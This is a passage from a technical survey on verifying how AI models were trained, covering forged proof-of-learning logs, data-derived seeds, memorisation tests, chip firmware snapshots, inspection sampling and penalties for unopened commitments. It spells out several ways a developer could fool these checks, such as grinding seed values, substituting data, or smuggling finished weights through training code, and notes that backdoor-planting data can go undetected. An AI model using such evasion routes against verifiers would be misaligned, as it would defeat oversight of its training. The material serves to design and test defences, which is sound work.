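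A public time-stamp helps much more against theft than against a lying developer. If the real owner publishes its log on the day training ends, a thief who later forges a log for the same weights will have a later time-stamp, however good the forgery. But when a developer lies about its own model, nobody else has an earlier log to contradict it.

### What the check leaves unproven

Later studies produced false logs that passed the original check, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists a forgery-resistant version as an open problem. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, including all seven designers of the original method, examined what anyone would have to prove to make the method secure.

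For each training step, there is a smallest tolerance that accepts, say, 99% of honest re-runs. Under some assumptions about how false updates are distributed, there is also a largest tolerance that keeps wrong acceptances below a chosen rate. If the smallest is above the largest, no tolerance meets both requirements. Fang and colleagues prove that these values exist, but nobody knows how to calculate them because the noise depends on the hardware, the software and the stage of training.

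They propose a tolerance that depends on the size of the update. If g is the logged change in the weights over a segment and g′ is the change in the re-run, the segment passes only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. This limits the difference in direction as well as in size. With α = 1, the difference is the shortest side of the triangle that g and g′ form, so the angle between them is less than 60 degrees. This rule stopped every attack they knew of, but they could not prove that it is the best possible.

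A pass therefore means that the logged step is plausible on that kind of hardware. The auditor should set the tolerance and the checkpoint interval itself, because a longer interval lets more noise build up and requires a larger tolerance.

A partial check is as good as a complete one only if the verifier picks a representative subset of updates, meaning one that is sure to include a false update whenever the log contains any. Fang and colleagues doubt that the largest updates form such a subset, because the size of one update doesn't show whether the others are genuine. Finding a representative subset would require knowing which updates the final model depends on, and researchers studying neural network training have not established that. Until they do, a partial check can only give a probability of detection, like the one in Berghoff's formula.

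Nobody has proven that knowing a model's final weights doesn't let someone construct a valid log leading to them with less computation. Some simple models have a single best solution, so anyone who trains one to the end gets the same weights, but deep networks have many solutions. When Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 repeatedly and changed only the random choices, the resulting weight vectors were about 71 apart, although the weight vector of one such network has a length of only about 55. Someone is therefore very unlikely to arrive at another person's weights by chance. Fang and colleagues also tried several ways of steering training towards known weights, but none succeeded. They believe that no efficient method exists at present but can't rule one out.

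In an ownership dispute, a log that passes verification is probably still decent evidence, especially if it has an early time-stamp. But an auditor shouldn't treat it as proof of how much computing power a developer used, because the link between a valid log and the computation needed to produce it is an assumption.

### Different data, nearly the same weights

Thudi and colleagues came to the problem of false logs from data protection law. European law gives people a right to have their data deleted, and a developer may then have to remove the influence of that data from a model. The most thorough way is to retrain the model without it. Thudi and colleagues show that a developer can't prove it has done this by presenting a log in which the data doesn't appear.

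They call a log valid if, at every step i,

d(wᵢ₊₁, g(wᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε,

where wᵢ are the weights, xᵢ is the batch, g now stands for the training rule and ε is the tolerance. (*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) uses the same definition.) A dataset D′ forges a dataset D if every log of exact training on D can keep all its checkpoints, exchange its batches for batches from D′, and still be valid. Suppose D′ is D without one person's records. The developer can then leave the model exactly as it is and present a valid log without those records.

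This is possible because a training step uses the average of the adjustments that the individual examples call for, and different batches can have almost the same average. The toy batches (10, 70) and (35, 45) have exactly the same average. Thudi and colleagues report that they also found substitutes for standard models and datasets. They also prove that two datasets that forge each other with no error can produce exactly the same sequences of weights, so even a complete set of checkpoints can't show which of the two the developer used. Removing the noise from training, so that a re-run needs no tolerance, would make substitutes much harder to find but would not rule them out in principle.

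In the simplest case, two training examples are identical. A developer could train on a pirated copy of a novel and declare a purchased copy with the same text. The weights and the hash of the text would be the same either way, so an auditor would need receipts or download records to tell which copy the developer used.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would collect training data from the internet and license it to AI companies for a share of their revenue. The trust would have to check that companies which claim to use its data train on nothing else, and it would face the same difficulty. A valid log that lists only the trust's documents would not be enough, because a company might have trained on other documents and listed the trust's documents in their place.

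*The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that such replacements are extremely rare among realistic data, so a forger would have to rely on highly unusual examples. If this is right, an auditor should read the declared data as well as repeat the training, because strange examples could reveal the forgery. But the argument is of little help with identical copies, which need not look unusual.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can't prove what it left out of training by presenting weights, or even a full series of checkpoints. They think the only claim anyone can audit is that the developer followed a particular procedure designed for outsiders to inspect.

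## 2023: committing to the data before training starts

The developer with the careful log could choose which data to declare after training, when it already knew which weights the data had to explain. Choi and colleagues prevent this by making the starting weights and the order of the data depend on every document in the dataset, so the developer has to settle on its data before the first training step.

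They call the problem Proof-of-Training-Data: convincing a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. The developer hands over a training transcript, which consists of the declared data D, the settings, and the checkpoints from the starting weights W₀ to the final weights W\*. If D\* is the data the developer really used, a valid protocol must satisfy

P(verifier accepts, if D = D\*) ≥ 1 − δ₁
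P(verifier rejects, if D ≠ D\*) ≥ 1 − δ₂,

where δ₁ and δ₂ are both much smaller than ½. The second line has to hold for every false transcript that a developer could feasibly compute, even with the true one in front of it. Choi and colleagues assume that a developer lies only if it expects to get away with it, so a high chance of detection should be enough.

Such a protocol needs faithfulness, which rules out invented checkpoints like those in the crude log, and uniqueness, which rules out substitute data like those in the careful log. It also has to restrict which training runs count, because otherwise the developer can easily break uniqueness by declaring W\* as its starting weights and taking no steps. Choi and colleagues dropped the two terms in the version they published at NeurIPS later that year and listed four kinds of false transcript instead. The developer may present a second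 dataset that leads to the same weights, declare data it didn't use, use data it didn't declare, or join checkpoints that no training connects.

The definition, taken literally, is stricter than anything Choi and colleagues achieve. A single undeclared document makes D differ from D\*, but a check that takes far less computation than training will almost certainly miss a few documents. The check has to take less computation because a government that repeated every training run in full would need as much computing power as all the developers together. Choi and colleagues describe their methods as heuristics without a proof, and focus on lies about a substantial share of the data.

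### A seed made from the data

There were two known ways to construct a second history. A developer could pick "random" starting weights close to W\*, because the statistical test for randomness is loose enough to let some of these through. Or it could look at the current weights and then invent a batch, or rearrange real examples, so that the next step goes in the direction it wants. Both depend on the developer already knowing W\* when it makes these choices.

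A random number outside the developer's control could make these choices instead. The verifier could supply one, but it would then have to take part before every training run. Choi and colleagues compute the number from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand),

where d₁ to dₐ are the documents, H is a hash function and ∘ means joining end to end. The inner hashes let a verifier recompute s from a list of hashes, without reading the documents. The outer hash makes s depend on all of them at once. The developer picks s_rand, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data with different seeds.

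Two public random generators then turn s into everything else:

W₀ = G₁(s) and order = G₂(s).

The documents at the end of the order stay out of training and form a validation set, which the verifier needs later for comparison. The developer can't pick these documents either. The second generator can allow for several passes through the data or a randomised curriculum.

Changing one bit in one document changes that document's hash. The outer hash then produces an unrelated s, from which the generators produce new starting weights and a new order for the whole dataset. After training, the verifier recomputes s from the declared data, compares W₀ with the first checkpoint, and tests whether the other checkpoints fit the data order. The developer doesn't need to publish s beforehand, because it could not have followed the order without already having the data.

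### Four documents by hand

The one-weight network from the previous section can show how the seed affects a forger. The developer actually trains on 30, 50, 10 and 70, but wants to declare 35 and 45 in place of 10 and 70. The hashes follow the same toy rules as before. To compute the outer hash, the developer goes through the list and combines the running result with the next hash (3 times the running result plus 7 times the next hash plus 1, keeping only the last two digits). The developer then combines the last result with s_rand, here 2, in the same way.

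The starting weight is the seed, which also determines the order of the documents. When the seed is divided by 4, the remainder gives the first document's position in the list, counting from 0. The quotient is then divided by 3 to choose from the remaining three documents in the same way, and that quotient is divided by 2 to choose from the last two. The true data give the seed 76. Dividing 76 by 4 gives 19 with remainder 0, so 30 comes first. Dividing 19 by 3 gives 6 with remainder 1, so the next document is 10, the second of 50, 10 and 70. Dividing 6 by 2 leaves remainder 0, so 50 comes third and 70 comes last.

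```
                true data       one changed      two replaced
documents       30 50 10 70     31 50 10 70      30 50 35 45
hashes          13 53 73 93     20 53 73 93      13 53 48 18
combined        11 45 87        32 08 76         11 70 37
seed            76              43               26
order           30 10 50 70     70 50 10 31      35 30 50 45
weights         76, 48, 54      43, 51.5, 36     26, 29.25, 38.375
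```

In the middle column, the developer changes only 30 to 31, and all four documents move. In the last column, the substitutes that worked well before now belong to a run that starts at 26 and ends near 38. The developer's model has the weight 54, so the developer can't declare those substitutes.

However, the developer can try other values of s_rand. With s_rand = 12, the substitute data give the seed 96, the order 30, 50, 35, 45 and the weights 96, 68 and 54. This history would pass any re-run and ends at the right weight, even though the developer never trained on two of the four documents. The developer can find this forgery easily because the toy example has only 100 seeds.

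A real developer also has more than 100 tries, since there are about 4.3 billion values of s_rand, and adding a space to any document gives another 4.3 billion tries. The protection therefore has to come from seeds rarely leading anywhere near W\*. Choi and colleagues argue informally that they rarely do, because a network's neurons can be reordered in a huge number of ways without changing its function. Training from the usual random starting weights is equally likely to lead to any of these arrangements. If the arrangements lie far apart, the chance of ending near one particular set of weights is negligible.

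That condition does not always hold. A linear model reaches about the same weights from any starting point, and a network trained to answer 0 to everything can end with all its weights at 0, in which case the arrangements coincide. Choi and colleagues leave open which conditions rule this out for ordinary networks. They also point to a possible loophole in which documents push the weights in the same direction whatever their current values. Such documents would work in any order, but nobody knew how to make them. The seed also doesn't help distinguish the pirated novel from the purchased one, because their text is the same.

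### The memorisation test

A verifier can compare the starting weights directly, but the order of the data is harder to check because the checkpoints don't list what went into them. Choi and colleagues found a trace of it. A language model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts the text, and training on a document lowers the loss on that document more than on others. They define memorisation as

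M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d,

with both losses measured at weights W. In their experiments, M was highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on d, and then slowly declined. The jump between two neighbouring checkpoints,

ΔM = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁),

shows the effect even more clearly.

To test the order, the verifier takes some documents that the developer claims to have used between checkpoints i − 1 and i, and counts how many have a larger jump than the median document in the whole dataset. If the declared order is false, each document has a 50% chance of being above that median. A count of 60 out of 100 would then happen by chance about 3% of the time, so it proves little, but 600 out of 1,000 would happen less than once in a billion times. The verifier can pool the counts from all the checkpoints, so it needs only a few documents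 from each.

The test can only identify which segment a document belonged to. Swapping two documents within the same segment would not change the count, so the developer has to save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data.

The same jumps can reveal data that the developer declared but left out. Take the value that only the lowest 10% of jumps in the validation set fall below. Few documents that the model really trained on should fall below it, say a share a. If the developer skipped a share κ of the segment, the skipped documents behave like validation documents, and the share of declared documents below the line is

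f = (1 − κ) · a + κ · 10% ≥ κ · 10%.

So κ can be at most f / 10%. With a = 1%, an honest segment gives a limit of 10%, and a segment with half its documents missing gives 55%. A high limit doesn't prove that anything is missing, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to investigate.

These tests are cheap because the verifier only has to run the model and never has to train it. For 1% of the documents in each segment, it measures the loss at both checkpoints. It also needs the loss on equally large samples from the validation set and from the rest of the training data. That makes four measurements, and each costs about a third as much as a training step on the same document:

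4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3% of the training computation.

The verifier can therefore test every segment. Because re-runs are compute-intensive, it re-runs only the segments that fail a test or in which the weights moved unusually far, plus a few chosen at random. The 1.3% doesn't include the re-runs or the hashing.

### Which lies the experiments caught

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. Training took 18,000 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. EleutherAI, the research group that trained the Pythia models, has published their checkpoints and the exact order of their training data.

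The tests caught transcripts that joined two different runs. In one, the first nine checkpoints came from one GPT-2 run and the rest from another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data from before it. A developer can hide the jump by inventing checkpoints along a straight line between the two runs, and can choose them so that the validation loss looks normal. But a 1% sample was enough to show that the invented checkpoints had not memorised the data declared for them. The result was the same for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia.

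The tests also detected missing data. When Choi and colleagues left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, the limits they calculated were consistently higher than for complete segments. This might matter to a regulator if a developer claims to have included safety training that it actually skipped. For the smallest Pythia model, the limit was too loose to be of much use. For the largest, the limit for honest segments was still about 5% when the researchers used only one checkpoint every 5,000 steps, so a developer may not have to store many checkpoints.

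Undeclared additions were harder to detect. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% more data, as program code, to a single segment of the GPT-2 run. The memorisation test detected neither addition, because the verifier can only test documents it knows about. But the weights changed more than in neighbouring segments, and re-running the segment without the extra data produced different weights. If the developer tries to hide the larger change by dropping an equal amount of declared data, the test for missing data applies. If it spreads the additions over much of the run, re-running a few random segments will probably catch one.

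None of these checks catches a modest addition to a few segments. Even the 5% of code is about 25 million tokens, roughly as much text as 200 novels. Choi and colleagues state that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or the few examples that plant a backdoor. In the preprint they wrote that re-runs could detect "even small amounts" of added data, but in the published version they claim this only for significant amounts or for data from a different source. *Training Witnesses* also argues that a convincing pattern of memorisation doesn't rule out undeclared data.

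Small direct changes to the weights also go undetected, and could also insert a backdoor. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer might hide a larger change by briefly training with a lower learning rate than it reported, so that the weights move less. They didn't test this, or most combinations of attacks. An auditor could use these tests to reject a transcript that is wrong about a large part of the training, but passing them is weak evidence that a particular book or backdoor is absent.

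### Evidence from larger models

These models were all tiny even by the standards of 2023, so it matters whether larger ones memorise in the same way. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, measured memorisation in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. To estimate how much training on a text improves a model's prediction of it, they took the improvement on the trained texts between two checkpoints and subtracted the improvement on texts the model had not seen. Apart from its scale, this quantity is the same as the average ΔM, although they arrived at it from econometrics.

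Lesci and colleagues used 14,300 training sequences, 2,000 unseen ones and 96 checkpoints, and found an immediate memorisation effect throughout the first pass through the data. The effect was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. It didn't last in the 70-million-parameter model, so a verifier could not detect a joined run in that model by testing for memorisation of earlier segments. Trends were similar across model sizes, and those in the 410-million-parameter model predicted those in the 12-billion-parameter one. An earlier study of the same models had found that a text's position in training made no difference to memorisation. Lesci and colleagues suspect the results differ because the two studies used different measures and statistics.

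The immediate effect shrinks with the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of training. Choi and colleagues had seen this weakening in the smallest Pythia model, where the jumps for trained and unseen documents nearly overlapped in the last 18 checkpoints, though the pattern was still clear in the 1-billion-parameter model. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) also finds that much of the word-for-word memorisation in Pythia happens before step 20,000 of 143,000. A verifier should probably take larger samples from the last segments.

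The order of the data can even be detected without any checkpoints. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the likelihood that finished models assigned to each training text, and correlated it with the text's position in training. Texts from later in the run tend to get higher likelihoods. The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but over enough texts they were extremely unlikely to be due to chance. The method also worked on models that others had trained further. It was tested on more than 40 such models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, derived from Pythia and OLMo, another open family. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a strong correlation by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million.

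This method uncovered a real false statement about training data. According to its documentation, the model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the deduplicated version of its dataset. But its likelihoods follow the order of the version with duplicates, which would happen by chance with probability 10⁻⁶⁰. Presumably somebody mixed up two files. A verifier with the two ordered lists and the final weights could have found the error without repeating any of the training.

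The calculation is exact only if the developer shuffled the data randomly. Kuditipudi and colleagues have to assume this, but a verifier who has checked a seed derived from the data would know it. A developer that doesn't want to disclose its whole dataset could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles, and let others run the test on that.

A developer could in theory avoid leaving such a trace by using a learning-rate schedule that makes a model retain early and late data equally well. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes such a schedule, but the rate would have to fall very quickly, and schedules like that have produced worse models in earlier work. The trace may be easier to read when training happens in distinct stages. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a model further in six stages and found that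 its internal activations for the material of each stage lay along a straight line, in the order of training.

Given these later studies, the memorisation test probably works better on large models than on the ones Choi and colleagues tried. But the studies examined models whose developers weren't trying to deceive anyone, so they provide little evidence of how well the full protocol would work against a developer that knows the tests.

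### Data that arise during training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers or actions, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model's own output is therefore part of the training data, and that output depends on the starting weights and all the training so far. The developer would need all the data to compute the seed, but it can't generate the data without the starting weights, which depend on the seed. Choi and colleagues therefore exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol, along with methods that train several models against each other. The exclusion matters more now than in 2023, because reinforcement learning has become a large part of training for developers' leading models.

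The proposed method for data that arrive in instalments uses a new seed for each one. The developer collects a first dataset D₁, computes s(D₁, s_rand) and trains on D₁ in the resulting order. It then collects D₂, computes a new seed from D₂, and continues training from the current weights. Once the developer has trained on an instalment, replacing any document in it would change the order of the whole instalment.

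Each instalment has to be large enough that the developer can't keep trying seeds until one gives a convenient order. With one checkpoint in the middle and one at the end, a verifier can tell only which half of the instalment a document was in. There are only 6 ways to split four documents into halves, so the developer could get any split in a handful of tries. With 132 documents there are more than 2¹²⁸ ways, too many to search. But an approximate match may be good enough for a forger, and the memorisation test is noisy, so an instalment should contain many more than 132 documents.

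Even with large instalments, the protection is weaker than with a single seed for the whole run. The developer knows the current weights when it assembles the next instalment, so it can again design documents to push them in a chosen direction. The random order makes this harder, because the developer can't plan how the weights will change once training on the instalment begins. If the instalments are short, however, the weights barely change before the developer can choose more data. Reinforcement learning often generates new data every few steps, so very little protection remains, and Choi and colleagues list a defence for this case as an open problem.

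A developer could still commit beforehand to the things that don't depend on the weights: the problems it will set, the scoring program, and the seed for the random choices in the model's answers. The committed files and the weights at each step would then determine the answers, and a verifier could regenerate some of them and compare. An exact comparison, though, would require the verifier's machine to produce the same tokens as the developer's.

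## 2023 to 2025: how a verifier gets a commitment opened

A developer that has published a hash can still refuse to produce the file behind it, or delete the file and claim that a disk failed. Binding only prevents the developer from substituting a different file. A verifier therefore needs a place where the developer can safely produce secret files, and a penalty for not producing them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how this could work for large training runs. Shavit wants governments to be able to enforce rules on training at home and check whether other states follow them. A rule might, for example, limit the total computation or forbid training on code that exploits security holes.

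### From the chip to the trusted cluster

In the earlier schemes, the developer chose what to hash, but Shavit adds a hash that the developer doesn't control. A large model doesn't fit into the memory of one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the weights, called a shard. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the low-level software built into it) briefly stops the chip, copies the shard to the developer's storage and computes its hash. The moments are random because the developer could otherwise load fake weights just before each one. The firmware then keeps the hash in memory that only it can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. In Shavit's calculations, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average.

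The hash tells the verifier nothing useful about the weights, but the developer now has to explain where the shard came from. The procedure goes like this:

1. During training, the developer saves the settings, the ordered data and a series of checkpoints.
2. From time to time, it reports the hashes that its chips have logged. With each one it submits a hashed training transcript, which contains the hashes of the settings, the checkpoints and the training examples.
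3. The verifier picks some chips and inspects them, to check that the hashes on them match the ones the developer reported. It also picks segments of the transcripts to re-run and a sample of the training data.
4. The verifier enters the hashes of the chosen files into a trusted cluster, an isolated set of computers that both sides trust. The developer supplies the files, and the cluster checks that they match the hashes.
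5. The cluster re-runs the training that led to a snapshot and compares the result with the shard.
6. The cluster reports only that the developer passed or failed. A failure leads to an investigation. After a pass, the verifier can use the same cluster to check the rules themselves, for instance by testing the final model on agreed benchmarks.

The cluster checks that the shard the developer supplies matches the chip's hash bit for bit. It also checks that the re-run comes close to the shard, as in Jia and colleagues' check, so the developer has to keep the shard itself and not just its hash.

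A developer that secretly trained on forbidden data will have snapshots from that training on its chips. If it can't erase them, it has to find a training history that uses no forbidden data but produces the same snapshots.

### Innocent histories for a guilty snapshot

The developer could falsely claim that the shard came from the random starting weights, before any training. It could also report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one ended, so that each stays below the legal limit. Shavit would prevent both by requiring every run to start from weights that a known generator produces from a short seed.

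The firmware could also log a hash of the settings and the data when training starts. This would prove that the developer chose them before the snapshot. The developer doesn't know at that point which weights the firmware will capture, so it can't design data that lead to them. Like deriving the seed from the data, this doesn't work for reinforcement learning.

Shavit calls the general requirement Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A false transcript counts as a forgery only if it differs substantially from the true one, either in its settings or in the number of examples someone would have to insert or delete to make the two match. Omitting a single document need not make a transcript a forgery, so this definition is more realistic than the one Choi and colleagues use. A protocol is J-efficient if checking takes at most J time, and F-hard if producing a forgery that is likely to pass takes at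 least F time. The printed formula, presumably by mistake, would allow a forgery that passes half the time. F should be as high as possible. Shavit had no protocol that provably achieves this and left it as an open problem.

The verifier also sees only one shard, so a forger might keep that shard and invent the rest of the network. Shavit argues informally that this wouldn't make forgery much easier, because the invented layers would need a believable training history of their own and would have to pass the right values to the real layers at every step.

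### Choosing what to open

As in Berghoff's partial check, the developer has to submit its hashes before it learns which parts the verifier will open. Otherwise, it could prepare only those parts honestly. The choice of parts must also be unpredictable, because a developer that can guess it could do the same.

Computing the choice from the published root doesn't solve this by itself. The developer could keep changing a nonce and recomputing the root until the formula picked only true segments. If each draw has a 96% chance of including a false segment, this takes about 25 tries.

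If the verifier drew the numbers itself, the developer might suspect it of picking the segments with the most valuable secrets. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use a coin-flip protocol to draw random numbers in a device that hashes a data centre's network traffic, and the same method would work here. Each side commits to a random number, and then both open their commitments. Suppose there are 2,500 segments, and the developer draws 1,730 and the verifier 2,115. The sum is 3,845, and subtracting 2,500 gives segment 1,345. Neither side can control the result, because each fixes its number before seeing the other's. But whoever opens second can see the result first and refuse to continue, so a refusal has to count against that side.

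The verifier can also keep its tests secret. Shavit points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, doesn't disclose all its methods. A developer that must commit to a transcript without knowing the tests may decide that forging one is too risky.

How many records does the verifier have to open? If a share p of them is false and it opens k at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is

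1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

This is Berghoff's formula turned round, since his gave the chance of missing them all. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a developer that misreports 0.1% of its records. With 3,200 random challenges, the chance of detection is

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

Making 3,200 challenges works about as well for a billion records as for a million. But the formula assumes that the verifier recognises every false record it opens. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of detecting one falls to 80%. If the developer needs only one false record among a million, 3,200 challenges have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

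A verifier can open thousands of small records with little compute, but re-running thousands of training segments takes far more. In the earlier example with 2,500 segments, the verifier had to repeat more than a third of the training to catch a handful of false ones. When only a few segments are false, the verifier therefore needs to supplement random re-runs with tests that take less compute.

### How many chips to inspect

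Shavit uses the same reasoning to estimate how many chips inspectors would have to check to have a 90% chance of catching a training run within 30 days of its end. The example run uses about 10²⁵ operations, 17 times as many as Chinchilla, the 2022 language model in the paper's title. Shavit assumes the world has 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as NVIDIA's H100.

Such a run needs about 38,000 chip-days, so a developer that wanted to finish it in 30 days would use about 1,270 chips. At one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a 95% chance of taking at least one in that time. The chance that a randomly chosen chip contains evidence of the run is therefore

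p = (1,270 / 10,000,000) × 95% ≈ 0.012%.

To reach 90%, inspectors need to check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this takes 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

Shavit calculates that stretching the run over more time reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%. The developer would use fewer chips, but the inspectors would also have more months in which to find one.

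The number of inspections needed rises with the number of chips and falls with the size of the training run. With 10 million H100s worldwide, catching a run the size of GPT-3's, which used about a thirtieth as much computation, would take 2.4 million inspections a year. For a single company with 100,000 H100s, 771 inspections a year would be enough to catch the larger run. The worldwide figure is probably out of date. Ten million was more than five times the global stock in 2022, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. But the largest training runs, which Shavit most wants to catch, have also grown.

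The estimate depends on several other assumptions. A snapshot from before the run passed the legal limit can't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there, so the guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit. Inspectors also need a complete list of chips and their owners, which Shavit proposes to compile by tracking chips from the few factories that can make them. Some chips would have to be exempt because the firmware can't reliably distinguish training from other work, such as climate modelling. The inspections would show only that no forbidden run took place on the chips the developer agreed to have monitored.

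The most doubtful assumption is that the firmware works as intended. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, but expects this to leave damage that an inspector would notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is less confident about features built into AI chips. It cites an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security features of this kind. Replacing 4 million flawed chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. As an alternative, the paper describes monitoring the chips with separate attached devices that both sides can examine.

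### When a file does not open

The rules have to count a failure to open a commitment as a breach. If the penalty for a missing file were a small fine, but a developer could lose its licence for a forbidden training run, a developer with something to hide would delete the file and pay the fine. Shavit compares refusing to open a commitment to a refusal in a financial audit, which is itself a sign of guilt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions that states could either presume that the refusing party broke the underlying rule, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a violation.

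Making refusal a separate violation is probably easier to defend, because the verifier doesn't have to claim to know what was in the file. But this only deters refusal if the penalty is about as severe as the penalty for the worst thing the file could have shown.

If the verifier treats a missing record like a false one, a developer gains no advantage by deleting records. A developer that has deleted 0.1% of its records faces the same 96% chance that at least one of 3,200 challenges selects a missing record. But an honest developer that has lost 0.1% of its records to faulty disks faces that chance too. The verifier can't tell the two developers apart, because in either case about three of the 3,200 requested records will be missing on average.

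An honest developer can protect itself by keeping a second copy of each file. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of being lost, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. The chance that any of 3,200 challenges fails is then about 0.3%. This is a good reason to make the developer responsible for losses, since only the developer can prevent them, and it can prevent most. A faulty program that overwrites both copies could still make an honest developer fail a challenge.

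The rules could let a developer report losses before each draw, but they would have to limit these reports, or the developer would report exactly the incriminating files as lost. Shavit suggests something similar for chips, where the verifier can investigate if one owner loses many of them or they are destroyed beyond recognition. For ambiguous findings in general, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists responses of increasing severity, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary shutdown of computing clusters or a partial penalty. The milder responses seem right for a few missing files, and the more severe ones for a flat refusal.

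It would also help if a developer could rebuild a lost checkpoint by repeating the training from the previous one. But the rebuilt file will match the old hash only if the repeated training produces exactly the same bits.

A government can use the law to enforce such rules on companies in its own country, but not on another state. Shavit acknowledges that the system depends on the continued consent of those it monitors. If a state refuses, the others can respond with sanctions or export controls, or stop complying themselves. The hash helps by identifying exactly which file the state has failed to produce.

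### How long to keep the files, and who pays

Shavit wants developers to keep their transcripts until the verifier has inspected them, which could be a fairly short time if inspections are monthly. But a problem may be discovered much later, like the pathogen advice in the first section. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that old programs might be worth keeping until better tests exist. This could deter cheating today, because a developer can't design a forgery to pass tests that nobody has invented yet.

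Developers should probably keep the files for at least as long as the model, or any model trained from it, is in use. Otherwise, Jia and colleagues' chain of logs would have a gap.

Small training runs add to the burden because a verifier with a single shard can't tell whether it came from a large run or a small one. Under Shavit's scheme, developers therefore need a transcript for every run on the inspected chips, including runs far too small to break any rule.

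Storing 2,000 checkpoints of the earlier model with 405 billion parameters would take about 8,100 TB, since each checkpoint takes up about 4 TB with Adam's running averages. Cankaya and colleagues put the price of a 28 TB hard drive at around €500 in early 2026. The developer would need about 290 drives, costing roughly €145,000, or twice that with a second copy. Even with servers and electricity, this is presumably a small part of the cost of training such a model.

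Keeping a full record of network traffic is more expensive. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year's output from a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would require €22.5 million of drives, still less than 1% of the data centre's cost. They call this estimate a pessimistic upper bound.

In these proposals, the developer stores its own files and the verifier keeps little more than the hashes. Giving the verifier a full copy instead would reveal what the commitments were meant to keep secret. The developer could leave an encrypted copy with a third party, but it could then claim to have lost the key instead of the file. Shavit also warns against making verification too demanding. Developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, and in arms control, very strict verification may have made states less willing to comply.

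Security and privacy may be bigger difficulties than money. Every stored checkpoint is another copy that someone could steal. Long storage can also conflict with a person's right to have their data deleted. The Merkle root stays valid after the developer deletes a document, but nobody can open the commitment to that document any more. The rules would need an exception for such cases, with some proof that the person asked for the deletion.

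### Re-running code that the developer wrote

Three long reports took up these ideas between late 2024 and 2025. All three describe a place where both sides can run computations on secret files, but each report relies on it differently.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes partial re-runs as one way to check a register of everything a data centre's chips have done. If the register is correct and accounts for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few are left for a forbidden training run. The report calls the trusted infrastructure for the re-runs "a tall order", and says a well-resourced state could probably get round many of the other methods of classifying what chips do.

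In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. They propose installing special verification hardware in data centres and building one data centre that both sides have verified, for computations that reveal no secrets. They conclude that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort.

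*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the most detailed account of what a re-run can prove. It follows Choi and colleagues in using re-runs to test faithfulness, but also restricts what a developer may declare, so that a false declaration is hard to construct. The restrictions are needed because the developer writes the program that the verifier re-runs. The "training" code could overwrite the weights at each step with finished values hidden in the training data. Every hash would still match, and every re-run would still produce the right checkpoint.

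To prevent this, the verifier could accept only code that changes the weights according to

wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ),

where gᵢ is the gradient, the adjustment computed from the model's error on batch i, and u is the rule that turns the gradients so far into an update. The verifier's own program connects the parts and runs each one in isolation. The rule u receives only gradients, so it can't read hidden weights from the data. A limit of, say, 10,000 characters on its code leaves no room to hide them there either. The verifier can also replace the developer's gradient calculation with one that it knows to be correct. This leaves mainly the code that computes the model's output and error, which a person or an AI model has to examine for tricks.

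Other restrictions also make forgery harder. The verifier could supply a number during training that affects all later computation, which would prove that the developer didn't prepare those results earlier. It could check that the model improved at roughly the usual rate for its size and data. If the developer has to account for all its computing time, it has little left for a forgery. This last restriction makes verification easier than in the problem Shavit set, where a forger may use more computing time than the original training took.

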